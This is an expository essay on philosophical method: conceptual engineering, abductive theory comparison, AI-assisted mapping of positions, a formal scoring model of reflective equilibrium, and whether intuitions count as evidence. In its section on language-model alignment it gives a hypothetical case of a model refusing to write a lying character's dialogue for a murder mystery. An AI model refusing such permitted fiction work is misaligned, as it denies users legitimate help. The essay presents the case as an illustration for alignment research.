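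Brun answers that whether a replacement changes the subject depends on what people need the concept for. Botanists count bananas and aubergines as berries but not strawberries, a classification that suits botany but doesn't help with cooking. The remedy is to state in advance which uses the new concept has to preserve. For the man who was punished, a new concept of freedom would have to preserve the connection between acting freely and deserving blame. But whether a concept compatible with determinism can do that is very close to the question he started with. Brun accepts Strawson's point when the ordinary concept is itself the subject of the enquiry.

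Philosophers now often use "conceptual engineering" for any deliberate redesign of a concept, including redesign for moral or political ends. In 2000, Sally Haslanger proposed defining "woman" partly in terms of social subordination, because she wanted the concept to help people fight that subordination. People disagree about what the concept of a woman is for, whereas zoologists largely agree about what they want from the concept of a fish.

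A machine that engineers concepts would therefore need someone to give it a purpose. It could then propose hundreds of definitions and check each for consistency and against a list of clear cases. But a developer looking for an exact test of manipulation might settle for counting false statements, because they are easy to count, and miss a system that manipulates people with carefully chosen truths.

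### Comparing whole theories

A counterexample can be enough to refute a definition, but scientists seldom abandon a theory over one awkward result unless they have a better theory. In *Armchair Philosophy*, Williamson (2019) recommends that philosophers compare whole theories in the same way. They should state each theory as a few general principles, work out what these imply about particular matters, and prefer the theory that best explains what they already know while being simple and strong, meaning informative. A theory that rules out almost nothing is unlikely to be wrong, but it explains little. Philosophers call this method abduction, or inference to the best explanation. According to PhilEvents' *Williamson on Abductive Philosophy* (2017), he thinks philosophers already reason this way to some extent and should do it more systematically.

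He finds a precedent in mathematics. Bertrand Russell wanted to derive mathematics from self-evident laws of logic, but found that some of the principles he needed weren't self-evident. In 1907 he concluded that people believe such principles because they can see that the consequences are true. We are surer that 2 + 2 = 4 than of any axiom from which a logician might derive it.

The liar paradox shows how the comparison works. It concerns the sentence "This sentence is not true." If the sentence is true, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. The contradiction comes from combining ordinary logic with the principle that calling a sentence true amounts to asserting it. One theory keeps ordinary logic and restricts the principle. Another keeps the principle and weakens the logic, for example by dropping the law that, for any claim, either it or its negation holds. Both can avoid the contradiction,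 and the second fits better with how people use the word "true". But mathematicians rely on that law constantly, so without it they would lose proofs that have nothing to do with the paradox, unless the theory adds special assumptions to recover them. Williamson favours keeping ordinary logic for reasons of this kind.

Exceptionless principles are hard to find in ethics or epistemology, so Williamson recommends building models, which are precise descriptions of simplified, imaginary cases. Biologists who wonder why no species needs three sexes to reproduce, for example, can write down rules for how such a species might reproduce and see what goes wrong. Philosophers have similarly used game theory to explain why everyone can end up worse off when everyone acts rationally. Williamson thinks that philosophers underestimate their progress since 1950 because they look for new laws and overlook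 better models.

Comparing theories by how well they fit the data requires some agreement about what the data are. Gettier judged that Smith has a justified true belief but not knowledge, and most epistemologists count this judgement among the data. But Brian Weatherson argued in *What Good Are Counterexamples?* (2003) that the judgement may be mistaken and knowledge might be justified true belief, because that theory is simple and agrees with most of our other judgements. Checking the theories against the data won't settle this, because the two sides disagree about whether the data include the judgement about Smith.

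Arguments can run into the same trouble. Suppose a philosopher argues that you know you have hands, and that if you know this, you also know you aren't a brain in a vat that a computer is feeding false experiences. She concludes that you know you aren't a brain in a vat. A sceptic accepts the conditional but denies the conclusion, and infers that you don't know you have hands. Jon Williamson (not Timothy Williamson) argues that appeals to intuition, evidence or truth can't settle such disputes. According to *The unexamined philosophy is not worth doing* (Shan 2022), he suggests appealing to ordinary standards of what is reasonable, which may at least shift the burden of proof to the sceptic.

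Timothy Williamson can reply that scientists also argue about their data and sometimes discard observations. He adds that we judge imagined cases with the same ability we use to judge what would happen if we took a different job, and that people couldn't make decisions if they were usually wrong about such things. This is a reason to trust many judgements about cases, but it doesn't help much when careful people disagree. His comparison with mathematics has a similar limit. Nobody seriously disputes that 2 + 2 = 4, but the moral judgements that everyone accepts, such as that torturing cats for fun is wrong, rarely decide between the leading moral theories.

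Philosophers also disagree about whether they should prefer simple theories. Shan describes an exchange in which Paul Horwich calls it irrational for philosophers to borrow this preference from science. Chris Daly replies that Horwich's charges are ill grounded and that philosophers can devise theories that unify and explain puzzling phenomena. Horwich does have a point about the evidence, since philosophers, unlike physicists, usually can't name simple theories of their own that went on to predict new observations.

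To follow this method, a machine would need a list of data, some idea of how much weight each deserves, and a way to measure simplicity. Working out what a theory implies should be easier for it, given how well AI systems now do in mathematics. Laas describes a recent book in which Louis Vervoort proposes to solve philosophical problems by first mapping the existing solutions and then finding a coherent theory that solves as many connected problems as possible. For example, a theory of causation should fit everyday thinking, scientific thinking, and the intuition that people are responsible for what they freely choose. Vervoort thinks that language models already do the mapping very well and will take over more and more of the theory-building. But a philosopher who thinks that nobody is ever responsible for anything would leave the intuition about responsibility off the list of data, and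 a machine would need to tell whether the philosopher was right.

### Maps instead of answers

Some philosophers don't think philosophy has to end in answers. Helen Beebee, for instance, wants it to aim for positions that "can withstand examination" rather than for knowledge. Noichl, in *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, argues that AI systems can help people orient themselves among the positions philosophers have already taken. Each philosopher adds a few arguments to a huge web of them, but nobody writes down the whole web, and Noichl proposes having machines do it.

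Noichl mapped the positions taken in 1,025 articles on the philosophy of AI. He used one program to pick out phrases that might name philosophical positions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then went through each article. For every position it found, it recorded a name, a definition drawn from the text, the passage that showed the author's attitude, and a score from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). This produced 6,059 distinct positions. Noichl linked articles by similar positions and by similar subjects, then combined both kinds of link into a map. Articles on the same subject ended up near each other, with opposing camps in separate clusters. For instance, the map separated those who accept John Searle's Chinese room argument, which is meant to show that running a program isn't enough for understanding, from those who reject it.

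A map like this succeeds if it accurately shows who holds which positions and which positions go together. Noichl's evidence is that the result looks sensible, and he doesn't report checking a sample of the scores by hand. GPT-4o could have mistaken an objection an author only discusses for one the author accepts. It could also have treated "functionalism" as one position in two papers that use the word differently. People could find such errors by reading the papers, so it is clearer what a machine would have to get right with this method than with the others.

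He recommended mapping partly because he doubted that language models would soon reason well enough to produce interesting philosophy. He complained in his essay that models couldn't reliably tell him which European countries begin with "Q", but this sort of evidence goes out of date quickly. A few weeks later, a newer model that was asked to proofread the essay pointed out that there are no such countries. Even if models became excellent philosophers, a map would still be useful, because people would need help finding their way around what the models wrote.

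Aiming for orientation doesn't remove the risk of being wrong. Noichl takes the term from a 1786 essay by Immanuel Kant, who imagines finding his way around a familiar room in the dark by touching one object whose place he remembers. If someone had swapped everything on the left with everything on the right, he would look for things in the wrong places. A reader with a bad map of philosophy would be in the same position. Even an accurate map shows only what people have already thought of. A perfect map of epistemology in 1962 would not have included Gettier's case, and would have made the old analysis of knowledge look safer than it was.

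An accurate map might not give its readers understanding either. Laas, drawing on Jessica Hullman, argues that people need understanding to connect a new solution to what they already know and to take responsibility for it. If nobody understands how a cancer treatment found by AI works, there is nobody to turn to when it goes wrong. So a machine would also have to explain why people hold the positions on the map. A good test would be whether readers could then answer an objection they hadn't seen before.

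### Could any of these be a procedure?

None of these philosophical methods is a procedure in the strict sense, like long division, where two people who follow the steps correctly get the same answer even if neither understands why the steps work. Brun's recipe comes closest to a set of instructions, but two philosophers could follow it faithfully and still define "free" differently because they had set different conditions in the second step. They could at least find the step where their choices differed, which is often difficult with two ordinary philosophy essays.

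Brun doesn't think better instructions would make the last step mechanical. Criteria like simplicity are inexact, and no rule determines how much similarity to give up for a given gain in fruitfulness. Users of Timothy Williamson's method face the same kind of choice between fit, simplicity and strength. All the methods also depend on judgements made beforehand. Jackson's method needs verdicts about cases, and Noichl had to decide which texts counted as philosophy before he could map anything.

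Some parts of philosophical work have a ground truth. A computer can often check whether a conclusion follows from its premises or whether a definition covers the listed cases, and a person can check whether an article takes the position a map assigns to it. A model trained on tasks like these might become very good at them and still choose badly when a firm judgement about a case conflicts with an otherwise good principle, because none of the methods has a rule for which to give up.

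## Reflective equilibrium as a procedure

Reflective equilibrium is a state in which a person's judgements about cases and general principles fit together after the person has revised each in the light of the other. The term also refers to the process of reaching that state. People start from their views on a topic and try to sum them up in a few principles. Where the views and principles conflict, people adjust one or the other, and they continue until nothing is left to adjust. Many philosophers would say that either a judgement or a principle may have to be given up, depending on how well everything fits together afterwards. Brun, Betz and Beisbart observe in *Reflective equilibrium* (2025) that the idea's popularity suggests it suits the way many philosophers are inclined to work.

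A machine could carry out reflective equilibrium only if someone specified exactly what changes, in what order, and when to stop, and for decades nobody did.

### Goodman, Rawls and Daniels

Nelson Goodman described the process in 1955, before it had a name. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, explain that he was trying to say what justifies an inference and the general principles behind it. Any argument for a rule of logic has to use some rule of logic, so no rule can be proved from nothing. Goodman answered that people justify a particular inference by showing that it follows an accepted rule, and justify the rule by showing that it agrees with the inferences they accept.

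Suppose someone adopts the rule that from "if A, then B" and "B", one may infer "A". The rule lets her conclude that Rex is a dog, because if Rex is a dog then Rex is an animal, and Rex is an animal. But Rex could be a cat, so she drops the rule. Later she judges that California is more likely to have a flood caused by an earthquake next year than to have a flood, but notices that this breaks the rule that two events together can't be more probable than either one alone. This time she will probably keep the rule and drop the judgement. Goodman admitted that justifying rules by inferences and inferences by rules is circular, but he thought the circle was harmless.

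John Rawls coined the term "reflective equilibrium" and used the method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to defend his principles of justice. He started from what he called considered judgements, such as "slavery is unjust", which people make calmly and confidently, without standing to gain from the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* points out that these judgements can be about anything from a particular institution to the abstract conditions that any moral view should meet. A judgement can therefore be as general as a principle, but it is a view the person already holds, whereas a principle is a proposed summary of such views.

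In 1979 Norman Daniels distinguished narrow from wide reflective equilibrium. The narrow version involves only judgements and principles, and a consistent bigot could bring those into agreement. The wide version adds background theories, such as theories about what a person is or how societies work. Suppose a doctor thinks it is fine to tell dying patients comforting lies, and holds a principle that permits it. Her judgement and principle agree, but if she learned that patients usually see through such lies and feel abandoned, she would have a reason to reconsider both.

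None of these philosophers gave exact rules for the order of the changes, and they were vague about when the process ends, saying only that the parts should cohere. *A formal framework for deliberated judgment* (2018) suggests a stricter test, under which an opinion counts as settled only if it would stay the same as the person heard new arguments. The test is sensible, but nobody can know that they have heard all the relevant arguments.

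### A score for equilibrium

Some critics doubted that the metaphor of balance described a definite method. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) responds with a formal model that a computer can run.

The model begins with a pool of sentences about some topic, together with their negations. A fixed list of valid arguments determines which sentences imply which others. A person's commitments are the sentences in the pool that she accepts. They can't include both a sentence and its negation, but they may contradict each other in less obvious ways. Her theory is a consistent set of sentences from the pool, called principles, and any sentence in the pool may serve as one.

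A score measures how good a combination of commitments C and theory T is, given the commitments the person started with:

Score = *a* × Account + *s* × Systematicity + *f* × Faithfulness

The weights *a*, *s* and *f* add up to 1, and Beisbart and colleagues set them to 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10 for their main examples. Each of the three measures has a maximum of 1. In the definitions, N is the number of sentences in the pool, not counting negations.

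- Account measures how well the theory fits the current commitments. It equals 1 − (d/N)², where d is a total of penalties: 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts, 1 for each commitment on which it is silent, and 0.3 for each sentence that it implies but the person hasn't accepted.
- Systematicity rewards theories that get a lot from a little. It equals 1 − ((p − 1)/m)², where p is the number of principles and m is the number of sentences that follow from them, including the principles themselves.
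- Faithfulness measures how much of the starting point survives. It equals 1 − (r/N)², where r is the number of initial commitments that the person has dropped or reversed. Adding new commitments costs nothing.

The process then alternates between two steps.

1. Keep the commitments fixed and choose the theory that gives the highest score.
2. Keep the theory fixed and choose the commitments that give the highest score.

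The procedure stops when neither step changes anything. When several options tie for best, the model keeps the current one if it is among them, and otherwise picks one at random.

The process always stops because each step changes the state only if doing so raises the score. It can therefore never return to a state it has left, and a finite pool allows only finitely many states. But the state it stops in may not have the highest possible score. Beisbart and colleagues say that a person is in full reflective equilibrium if her state has the highest possible score and her theory implies all of her commitments and nothing else.

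### An example about lying

The example in this part is illustrative. The formula is the real one, but the sentences, and the scores that follow from them, are made up to show how it works. Suppose the pool contains five sentences and their negations:

- *Strict*: Every lie is wrong.
- *Harm*: A lie is wrong only if it does more harm than good.
- *Party*: It is wrong to lie to a friend to get her to her surprise party.
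- *Murderer*: It is wrong to lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding.
- *Roses*: It is wrong to promise a dying man that you will look after his roses when you don't intend to.

The first two are the candidate principles. *Strict* implies that all three lies are wrong. We assume that each lie does more good than harm, so *Harm* implies that none of them is wrong, and the two principles contradict each other.

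Anna starts with three commitments. She thinks the lies to the friend and the murderer are fine, but the false promise to the dying man is wrong. Neither principle fits all three, since *Strict* conflicts with two of them and *Harm* with one.

She could adopt *Harm* and change her mind about the roses. If she also accepts everything else that *Harm* implies, including that *Strict* is false, her theory and commitments match exactly, so account is 1. Her theory has a single principle, so systematicity is 1. She has reversed one initial commitment out of a pool of five sentences, so faithfulness is 1 − (1/5)² = 0.96. Her score is 0.35 + 0.55 + 0.10 × 0.96 = 0.996.

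She could also keep all three judgements and use them as her theory. They imply that both general principles are false, and if she accepts this, account is 1. Faithfulness is also 1. But she now needs three principles to derive five sentences, so systematicity is 1 − (2/5)² = 0.84. Her score is 0.35 + 0.55 × 0.84 + 0.10 = 0.912, so *Harm* still has the highest score.

The result changes if she cares less about systematicity and more about faithfulness. One combination of weights that Freivogel (2023) tried in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* is 0.46 for account, 0.10 for systematicity and 0.44 for faithfulness. The table gives the scores for both sets of weights, rounded to three decimal places, and includes the position in which Anna adopts *Strict* and reverses two judgements.

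| Anna's final position | Weights 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | Weights 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 |
|---|---|---|
| *Harm*, giving up her view on the roses | 0.996 | 0.982 |
| Her three judgements as the theory | 0.912 | 0.984 |
| *Strict*, giving up two judgements | 0.984 | 0.930 |

The alternating steps find the winner in both cases. With the first set of weights, Anna starts by choosing *Harm* because it is a single principle that fits two of her three judgements. In the second step she gives up the judgement about the roses, and after that nothing changes. With the other weights, she starts with her three judgements as the theory, then adds that both general principles are false, and stops.

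Few philosophers would call three verdicts a theory, because they explain nothing and don't help anyone judge another lie. Only the model's systematicity measure discourages such lists. But in *Trivial Endpoints*, an appendix to a later assessment of the model, Freivogel and Sebastian Cacean note that this measure doesn't distinguish between one-principle theories by how much they cover. A theory consisting only of *Roses* would be exactly as systematic as *Harm*.

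Unlike the methods in the last section, the model has a rule for whether to give up the judgement or the principle. But the result depends on the weights, and someone has to choose them. Beisbart and colleagues consider whether only a narrow range of weights counts as "reflective equilibrium", or whether the right weights depend on the topic. They also consider letting each person choose her own, but acknowledge that the method then gives little specific advice and can look arbitrary. Anna, for example, could choose weights that let her keep whatever she wanted.

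The model also treats all commitments as equally firm. In Freivogel's example, someone starts with the two usual verdicts on the trolley problem and the view that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages. The process leads them to adopt the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone, and so to reverse the verdict that one may divert the trolley. A person who was very sure of that verdict would look for another principle. Beisbart and colleagues say that weights for commitments would be easy to add, and that they left them out to keep the model simple.

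### Does the process find the best state?

Beisbart and colleagues ran their model from 500 random starting points on a small pool, and 95% of the runs ended in a state with the highest possible score. When they instead varied the weights at random, 88% did.

The model did less well in a much larger study. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, ran four versions of it on the same 144,000 combinations of starting commitments, arguments and weights. In the introduction, they compare the possible states to squares on a chessboard. The original process searches one row or column at a time, considering either every theory for the current commitments or every set of commitments for the current theory. It can therefore stop on the best square in its row and column even though a better one lies on a diagonal, because reaching that square would require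 changing the theory and the commitments at the same time.

People can't survey a whole row either. Each sentence can be accepted, rejected or left open, so even seven sentences allow 2,187 sets of commitments. Freivogel mentions that a careful application of the method to a principle about taking precautions involved more than a hundred elements. A hundred sentences would allow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ sets, far too many for a computer to check. So Freivogel and Cacean also tested versions that change at most one sentence at each step, which is closer to what Goodman described.

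*Global Optima and Fixed Points* reports that 76% of the different end states the original model reached had the highest possible score. The figures for the two piecemeal versions were 45% and 33%, and they fell as the pool grew. This is awkward because the piecemeal versions are meant for pools too large for the original. The original model's runs found 49% of all the states with the highest possible score, and one piecemeal version's runs found only 14%.

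The results vary so much with the weights and the size of the pool that Freivogel and Cacean draw no general conclusion about how well the versions work. Still, someone who reasons in small steps and finds nothing more to fix has only weak evidence that no better position exists. She might do better to restart from a different theory and compare the positions she reaches.

### Do different people end up in the same place?

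Peter Singer objected to Rawls in 1974 that people who start from different judgements may end in different equilibria, and many critics have repeated the point. Freivogel tested this objection by simulation. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments over pools of seven sentences and gave each two random sets of initial commitments, for a total of 26,000 starting points. He weighted account at 0.55, systematicity at 0.35 and faithfulness at 0.10.

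About half of the starting points, 13,621, led to at least one full reflective equilibrium. Of these, 10,440 led to only one. The rest could lead to different equilibria, even with the same person, arguments and weights, because the model broke ties at random. Freivogel looked at the 2,444 pairs in which each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium. Both starting points led to the same equilibrium in 648 pairs, or about 27%.

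He also used a weaker standard of agreement. Two people's commitments are compatible if they could be combined without contradiction, even if one person has views on questions that the other leaves open. Only 7% of the pairs were compatible at the start, compared with 31% at the end. However, two sets of commitments count as incompatible if either contradicts itself, and the random initial commitments often did. Some of the improvement must therefore come from people removing contradictions from their own views. The process also made 17% of the initially compatible pairs incompatible.

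Agreement also depends on the weights. When systematicity had a weight of 0.55, 34% of pairs reached the same equilibrium. With the weights that let Anna keep her list, only 15% did. Freivogel suspects that systematicity increases agreement because few theories are both simple and far-reaching, so people who insist on such a theory have fewer to choose from. If he is right, their agreement is not much evidence that the theory is true, since two people who both insisted on the shortest theory would often agree too.

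A harsher version of the objection is that with reflective equilibrium anything goes. To test this, Freivogel took 30 sets of arguments and ran the model from all 2,186 possible non-empty sets of initial commitments. Typically 870 of these led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only about 22 different equilibria. So the method ruled out most combinations of views but no individual view. In all 30 cases, every sentence in the pool belonged to some equilibrium, and so did its negation.

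Freivogel replies that the simulated people never meet, whereas real people who discovered that others had reached the opposite conclusion would have a reason to think again. That seems right, but it is unclear whether thinking again would bring them together or drive them further apart. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model of a whole community. Every member was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but the community rarely settled on a small number of equilibria. These models cannot establish whether ideal reasoners would eventually agree.

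### Bad judgements in, bad judgements out

Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett argued in 1980 that some equilibria are unreasonable, which would make disagreement matter more. Many people commit the gambler's fallacy. After a long run of red at roulette, they expect black because it is "due". Suppose such a gambler states his rule, that an outcome becomes more likely the longer it has failed to occur. The rule agrees with his inferences, and he accepts both. Goodman's account then seems to imply that his inferences are justified. Stich and Nisbett found a nineteenth-century logic textbook that taught the rule.

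A defender can answer with wide reflective equilibrium. On a European roulette wheel, 18 of the 37 pockets are black. If spins are independent, the probability of black is 18/37 after one red or ten. A gambler who believes that spins are independent therefore can't consistently hold the rule that black becomes more likely after a run of reds. If he considers all his views together, he should drop the rule. But a gambler who thinks that past results affect later spins can keep the rule and still reach a wide equilibrium.

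Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised a similar objection in ethics in 2010. They imagined someone whose considered judgements include that people are morally required to kill at random now and then. He could follow the method perfectly and end up with a view that nobody should hold. If we require the method to start only from reasonable judgements, we have to do most of the work of telling good views from bad ones before the method begins.

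Beisbart and colleagues reply to the related charge that the method is too conservative by saying that this depends on the weights, since putting less weight on faithfulness makes people readier to change. That reply works for someone like Anna, whose views don't quite fit any principle, but not for a consistent fanatic. Suppose Boris starts out believing *Strict* and everything that follows from it, including that it is wrong to lie to the murderer. His theory matches his commitments, he has one principle, and he has changed nothing, so account, systematicity and faithfulness are all 1. His score is therefore 1 for any choice of weights, and the process never changes his views.

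Defenders therefore need more than fit. Baumberger and Brun argue in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding* that reflective equilibrium requires more than a coherent position. Supporters add, among other conditions, that some commitments must have credibility of their own. This is probably the best reply to Kelly and McGrath, but the method loses part of its appeal as a procedure, because someone has to say which judgements are credible and why, and neither the score nor the alternating steps help with that.

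### Starting from foundations instead

Singer's second complaint was about where judgements come from. People may have inherited their verdicts about particular cases from religions they no longer believe in, or from customs that suited societies long gone. If so, he saw no reason to adjust a theory to fit those verdicts. He thought it better to set them aside and start from principles that are as close to self-evident as possible, as the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had tried to do. This kind of view is called foundationalist, because it holds that some beliefs support the rest without needing support from them.

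Singer's history is plausible for many judgements, such as the old condemnation of lending money at interest. But general principles have a history too, and "every lie is wrong" is as likely to come from religion as any verdict about a case. People also have to decide which principles are self-evident. They often reject a candidate because it has a terrible consequence, as *Strict* does in the case of the murderer, and then they are using a judgement about a case. Singer could answer that this is a bad habit. Reflective equilibrium doesn't settle whether such judgements deserve any weight, which is a question about intuitions, because the method starts by giving them some.

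Rawls's approach is close to Singer's. Rawls allowed considered judgements at every level of generality, so Sidgwick's axioms could enter the process as commitments. Someone who was certain of the axioms and placed no trust in verdicts about cases would then arrive at the theory Singer wanted. But because the method can accommodate Singer so easily, it gives little guidance on how to reason.

### Reflective equilibrium and language models

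Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) criticises foundationalism as a basis for this and uses Daniels's wide reflective equilibrium to describe alignment instead. People make judgements about cases when they rate a language model's answers, a document like Claude's constitution supplies principles, and psychology or law can supply background theories. The comparison also covers red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave and so find cases nobody had considered. Suppose a tester finds that a model trained never to deceive anyone refuses to write dialogue for a lying character in a murder mystery. The developers can rewrite the principle to allow fiction, or they can decide that the refusal was right.

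In this picture, though, the developers, rather than the model, move back and forth between principles and cases. If they only train the model to match the result, it may end up with views that fit together without having revised anything, much like Boris. The ratings also come from many people who disagree with each other, so they are not one person's considered judgements. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* mentions that Rawls also gave the method the practical purpose of finding principles that the members of a society would reliably agree to. That purpose suits a company with millions of users better than the search for moral truth does, although principles that everyone accepts may still be wrong.

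Carlsmith suggests that researchers let an AI system work towards equilibrium in its own ethical and philosophical views, perhaps even letting it modify itself in a safely contained setting, and then study the result. A comment on the forum post *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"* points out that a person might have several possible equilibria, depending on the order in which she hears the arguments, or none, if she keeps wandering between positions. This is very hard to study in people, because nobody can make a person forget an argument and hear it again in a different order. But researchers can restart a language model from exactly the same state as often as they like, so they could measure how often it reaches the same conclusions. If it rarely did, there would be little reason to trust any one of them, though even a model that always reached the same conclusions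 might be reliably wrong, as a model of the consistent gambler would be.

Carlsmith's essay says only that philosophers typically work by reflective equilibrium. One commenter warns against making the method part of the definition of human-like philosophy, suspecting that this would be a philosophical mistake, and cites Singer, Howard Nye and Jeff McMahan as critics of the method. If developers defined good philosophy as reaching equilibrium, a system that found Singer's argument convincing would count as bad at philosophy, and they might train it out of that view without considering whether Singer was right. They could avoid this by defining equilibrium broadly enough to include Singer's approach, but then the definition would give them little guidance on what to train for.

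## Intuitions as evidence, in people and in language models

Most philosophical methods, including reflective equilibrium, give judgements about cases some weight from the start. Gettier's argument that justified true belief isn't enough for knowledge, for example, depends on the judgement that Smith, who has such a belief, doesn't know. If such judgements aren't evidence, philosophers who rely on them are only reporting their opinions. A language model also produces a verdict on Smith, and anyone who wants its help with philosophy has to decide how much weight to give that verdict.

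### Seemings, judgements and mastery

An intuition is a judgement about a case or principle that a person doesn't consciously infer from anything else. This definition is loose, since it would include someone's judgement, on looking out of the window, that it is raining. Philosophers have proposed narrower accounts.

George Bealer thinks an intuition is an intellectual seeming, a conscious state in which a claim seems true, much as one line can look longer than another. He gives the example of de Morgan's laws, one of which is that "not both A and B" is equivalent to "not A, or not B". At first the law may seem neither true nor false, but after a moment's thought it just seems true. The comparison with sight explains how a claim can still seem true to someone who doesn't believe it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them. Similarly,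 it seems true that a heap of sand is still a heap after losing one grain, even to someone who has noticed that repeating the step would make a single grain a heap. Hunt explains that if intuitions resemble sensory experiences, they are plausibly a basic source of evidence in philosophy, which mere beliefs are not.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012), Timothy Williamson finds no such state in himself when he thinks about Gettier's case, only an inclination to believe that Smith doesn't know. On this view, intuitions are ordinary judgements, or inclinations to judge, no different in kind from judging that a neighbour's dog looks ill. In *Philosophical 'intuitions' and scepticism about judgement* (2004), Williamson urges philosophers to accept that others can always contest their evidence, and to stop using talk of intuition to hide this. The evidence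 against the old analysis of knowledge is then the fact that Smith doesn't know, rather than the fact that this seems true to Gettier.

A third account treats intuitions as displays of conceptual competence. Kirk Ludwig suggests that someone has an intuition when she forms a belief solely because she is competent with the concepts involved. For example, someone who thinks a square could have five sides hasn't grasped what a square is. This would explain why intuitions are often right, since getting such cases right is part of having the concept. But people who understand "heap" still have false intuitions about heaps. People also can't easily tell by introspection whether competence alone produced a belief or a persuasive lecturer helped. And the competence must involve more than knowing which words are synonyms. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition [Addendum]* points out that many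 intuitions, probably including "Nothing can be red and green all over", don't become truths of logic when one synonym replaces another.

These accounts differ on what a machine would need in order to have intuitions. If Bealer is right, a system with no conscious states has none, whatever it outputs. If Williamson is right, any system that makes judgements has them. On the mastery account, the system would need the concept of knowledge, and testers could look for evidence of that in how it handles new cases.

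### Cappelen's denial

Herman Cappelen argued in *Philosophy Without Intuitions* (2012) that philosophers don't rely on intuitions. He and Max Deutsch examined famous thought experiments and found arguments where other readers had seen appeals to intuition. Gettier, for instance, supports his claim that Smith lacks knowledge by pointing out that the coins Smith counted are not the coins that make his belief true.

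The main reply is that a verdict can have support of its own even when someone also argues for it. John Bengson and Michael Devitt both make this point, and Bengson adds that the texts contain many phrases that plausibly refer to intuitions. Gettier's explanation works only for readers who think that this sort of mismatch prevents knowledge, and many of them probably think so because of cases like Smith's. Cappelen can answer that arguments in every subject start from undefended premises, and that physicists don't call theirs intuitions.

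The disagreement matters less than it might appear to. Even if Cappelen is right, and a survey of people's intuitions doesn't directly challenge anything philosophers do, someone who learned that half of all careful readers reject one of Gettier's undefended premises would still have a problem, whether or not she called the premise an intuition.

### An argument that intuitions are evidence

Defenders of intuition usually start from a claim that hardly anyone doubts and argue that the same support extends to more interesting ones. One version goes like this:

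1. People are justified in believing that if Ann is taller than Bob, and Bob is taller than Carol, then Ann is taller than Carol.
2. Observation, memory and testimony don't fully explain this justification.
3. What explains it is that the claim seems true to people who understand it.
4. If seeming true gives people some justification for this claim, it also gives them some for other claims that seem true in the same way, unless they have a reason for doubt.
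5. It seems true in the same way that Smith doesn't know.
6. So people have some justification for believing that Smith doesn't know, unless they have a reason for doubt.

Few people would reject premise 1. A follower of Quine might reject premise 2 and say that the claim about height is justified as part of a body of beliefs that works well as a whole. But people need to judge which observations support which beliefs, and it is hard to see how they could learn to do that from observation alone. Someone who accepts the mastery account would change premise 3, because on that account the justification comes from understanding and the seeming is a by-product. She can keep the rest of the argument if she also thinks that understanding "knowledge" is enough to settle Smith's case.

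Premise 4 is more controversial. Robert Cummins argued in 1998 that nobody should trust a source of evidence without checking it against another, and that we have no way besides intuition to find out whether Smith knows. The usual reply is that the demand for checking can never be fully met, because the second source would need checking too, and so on. That is true, but we can at least check sight against touch, and we have nothing comparable for intuitions about knowledge.

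Gilbert Harman raised a different problem for moral intuitions. We have to mention a particle to explain why a physicist saw a track in a cloud chamber, but we need only mention someone's upbringing and psychology to explain why she judges that a surgeon must not kill one patient to save five others. Her judgement therefore doesn't seem to be evidence of a moral fact. But the principle that people should believe only what helps to explain their experiences doesn't itself help to explain anyone's experiences, so by its own standard nobody should believe it.

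Many attacks on intuition undermine themselves, because they rely on an intuition about what counts as good evidence. Defenders are accused of using intuitions to support intuitions, like a fortune-teller who asks her crystal ball whether it is reliable. They can reply that people also need memory to defend memory. This shows that a source of evidence people trust has the same problem, but it doesn't show that people's intuitions about unusual cases are reliable.

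Premise 5 leaves open who has the intuition that Smith doesn't know. Until about 2000, the people who reported such intuitions in print were mostly philosophers at Western universities.

### Surveying people about Gettier cases

In a 2001 study, Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich gave American university students a Gettier case. Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for years, so Bob thinks she drives an American car. He doesn't know that someone has stolen the Buick, or that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to say whether Bob really knows that Jill drives an American car or only believes it. About a quarter of the students with Western backgrounds said he really knows, compared with more than half of the East Asian students and about 60% of those with family origins in the Indian subcontinent.

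The result seemed to support a simple argument for scepticism. If people from different cultures understand a case equally well and still disagree about it, and nobody can show that one group judges better, then nobody should be confident in either verdict. Ernest Sosa, who defends the use of intuitions, accepts that enough disagreement would be a problem, but he doubts that the surveys have shown it. For example, students may fill in the story differently. One who assumes that Jill would only buy American cars could reasonably say that Bob knows, because Bob may have good evidence about her tastes as well as about her Buick. People can also use "know" to mean little more than "feel sure".

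The study was also small, with only 23 students in each of the two Asian groups. Hamid Seyedsayamdost, and separately Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan, repeated the experiment and did not find the difference. Edouard Machery and colleagues then gave Gettier cases to people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States. In all four countries, people tended to deny that the character had knowledge, even though he had a justified true belief. Machery's group later found that the judgement was also widely shared across 24 sites in 23 countries and 17 languages. In 2021 Joshua Knobe, a founder of experimental philosophy, used a large body of such evidence to argue that intuitions are surprisingly stable across cultures, sexes and levels of education.

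So the best-known evidence of cultural variation has not held up. This removes a reason to doubt the verdict on Smith, but it doesn't prove the verdict true.

### Do philosophers have better intuitions?

Philosophers can also reply to the surveys that they may not need to ask the public about knowledge, just as physicists don't ask the public about particles. Experience does improve intuitive judgement in some fields. An experienced nurse, for example, can sense that a newborn has an infection before she can say why. But she later finds out whether the baby was ill, while philosophers get no such feedback on their judgements about what counts as knowledge.

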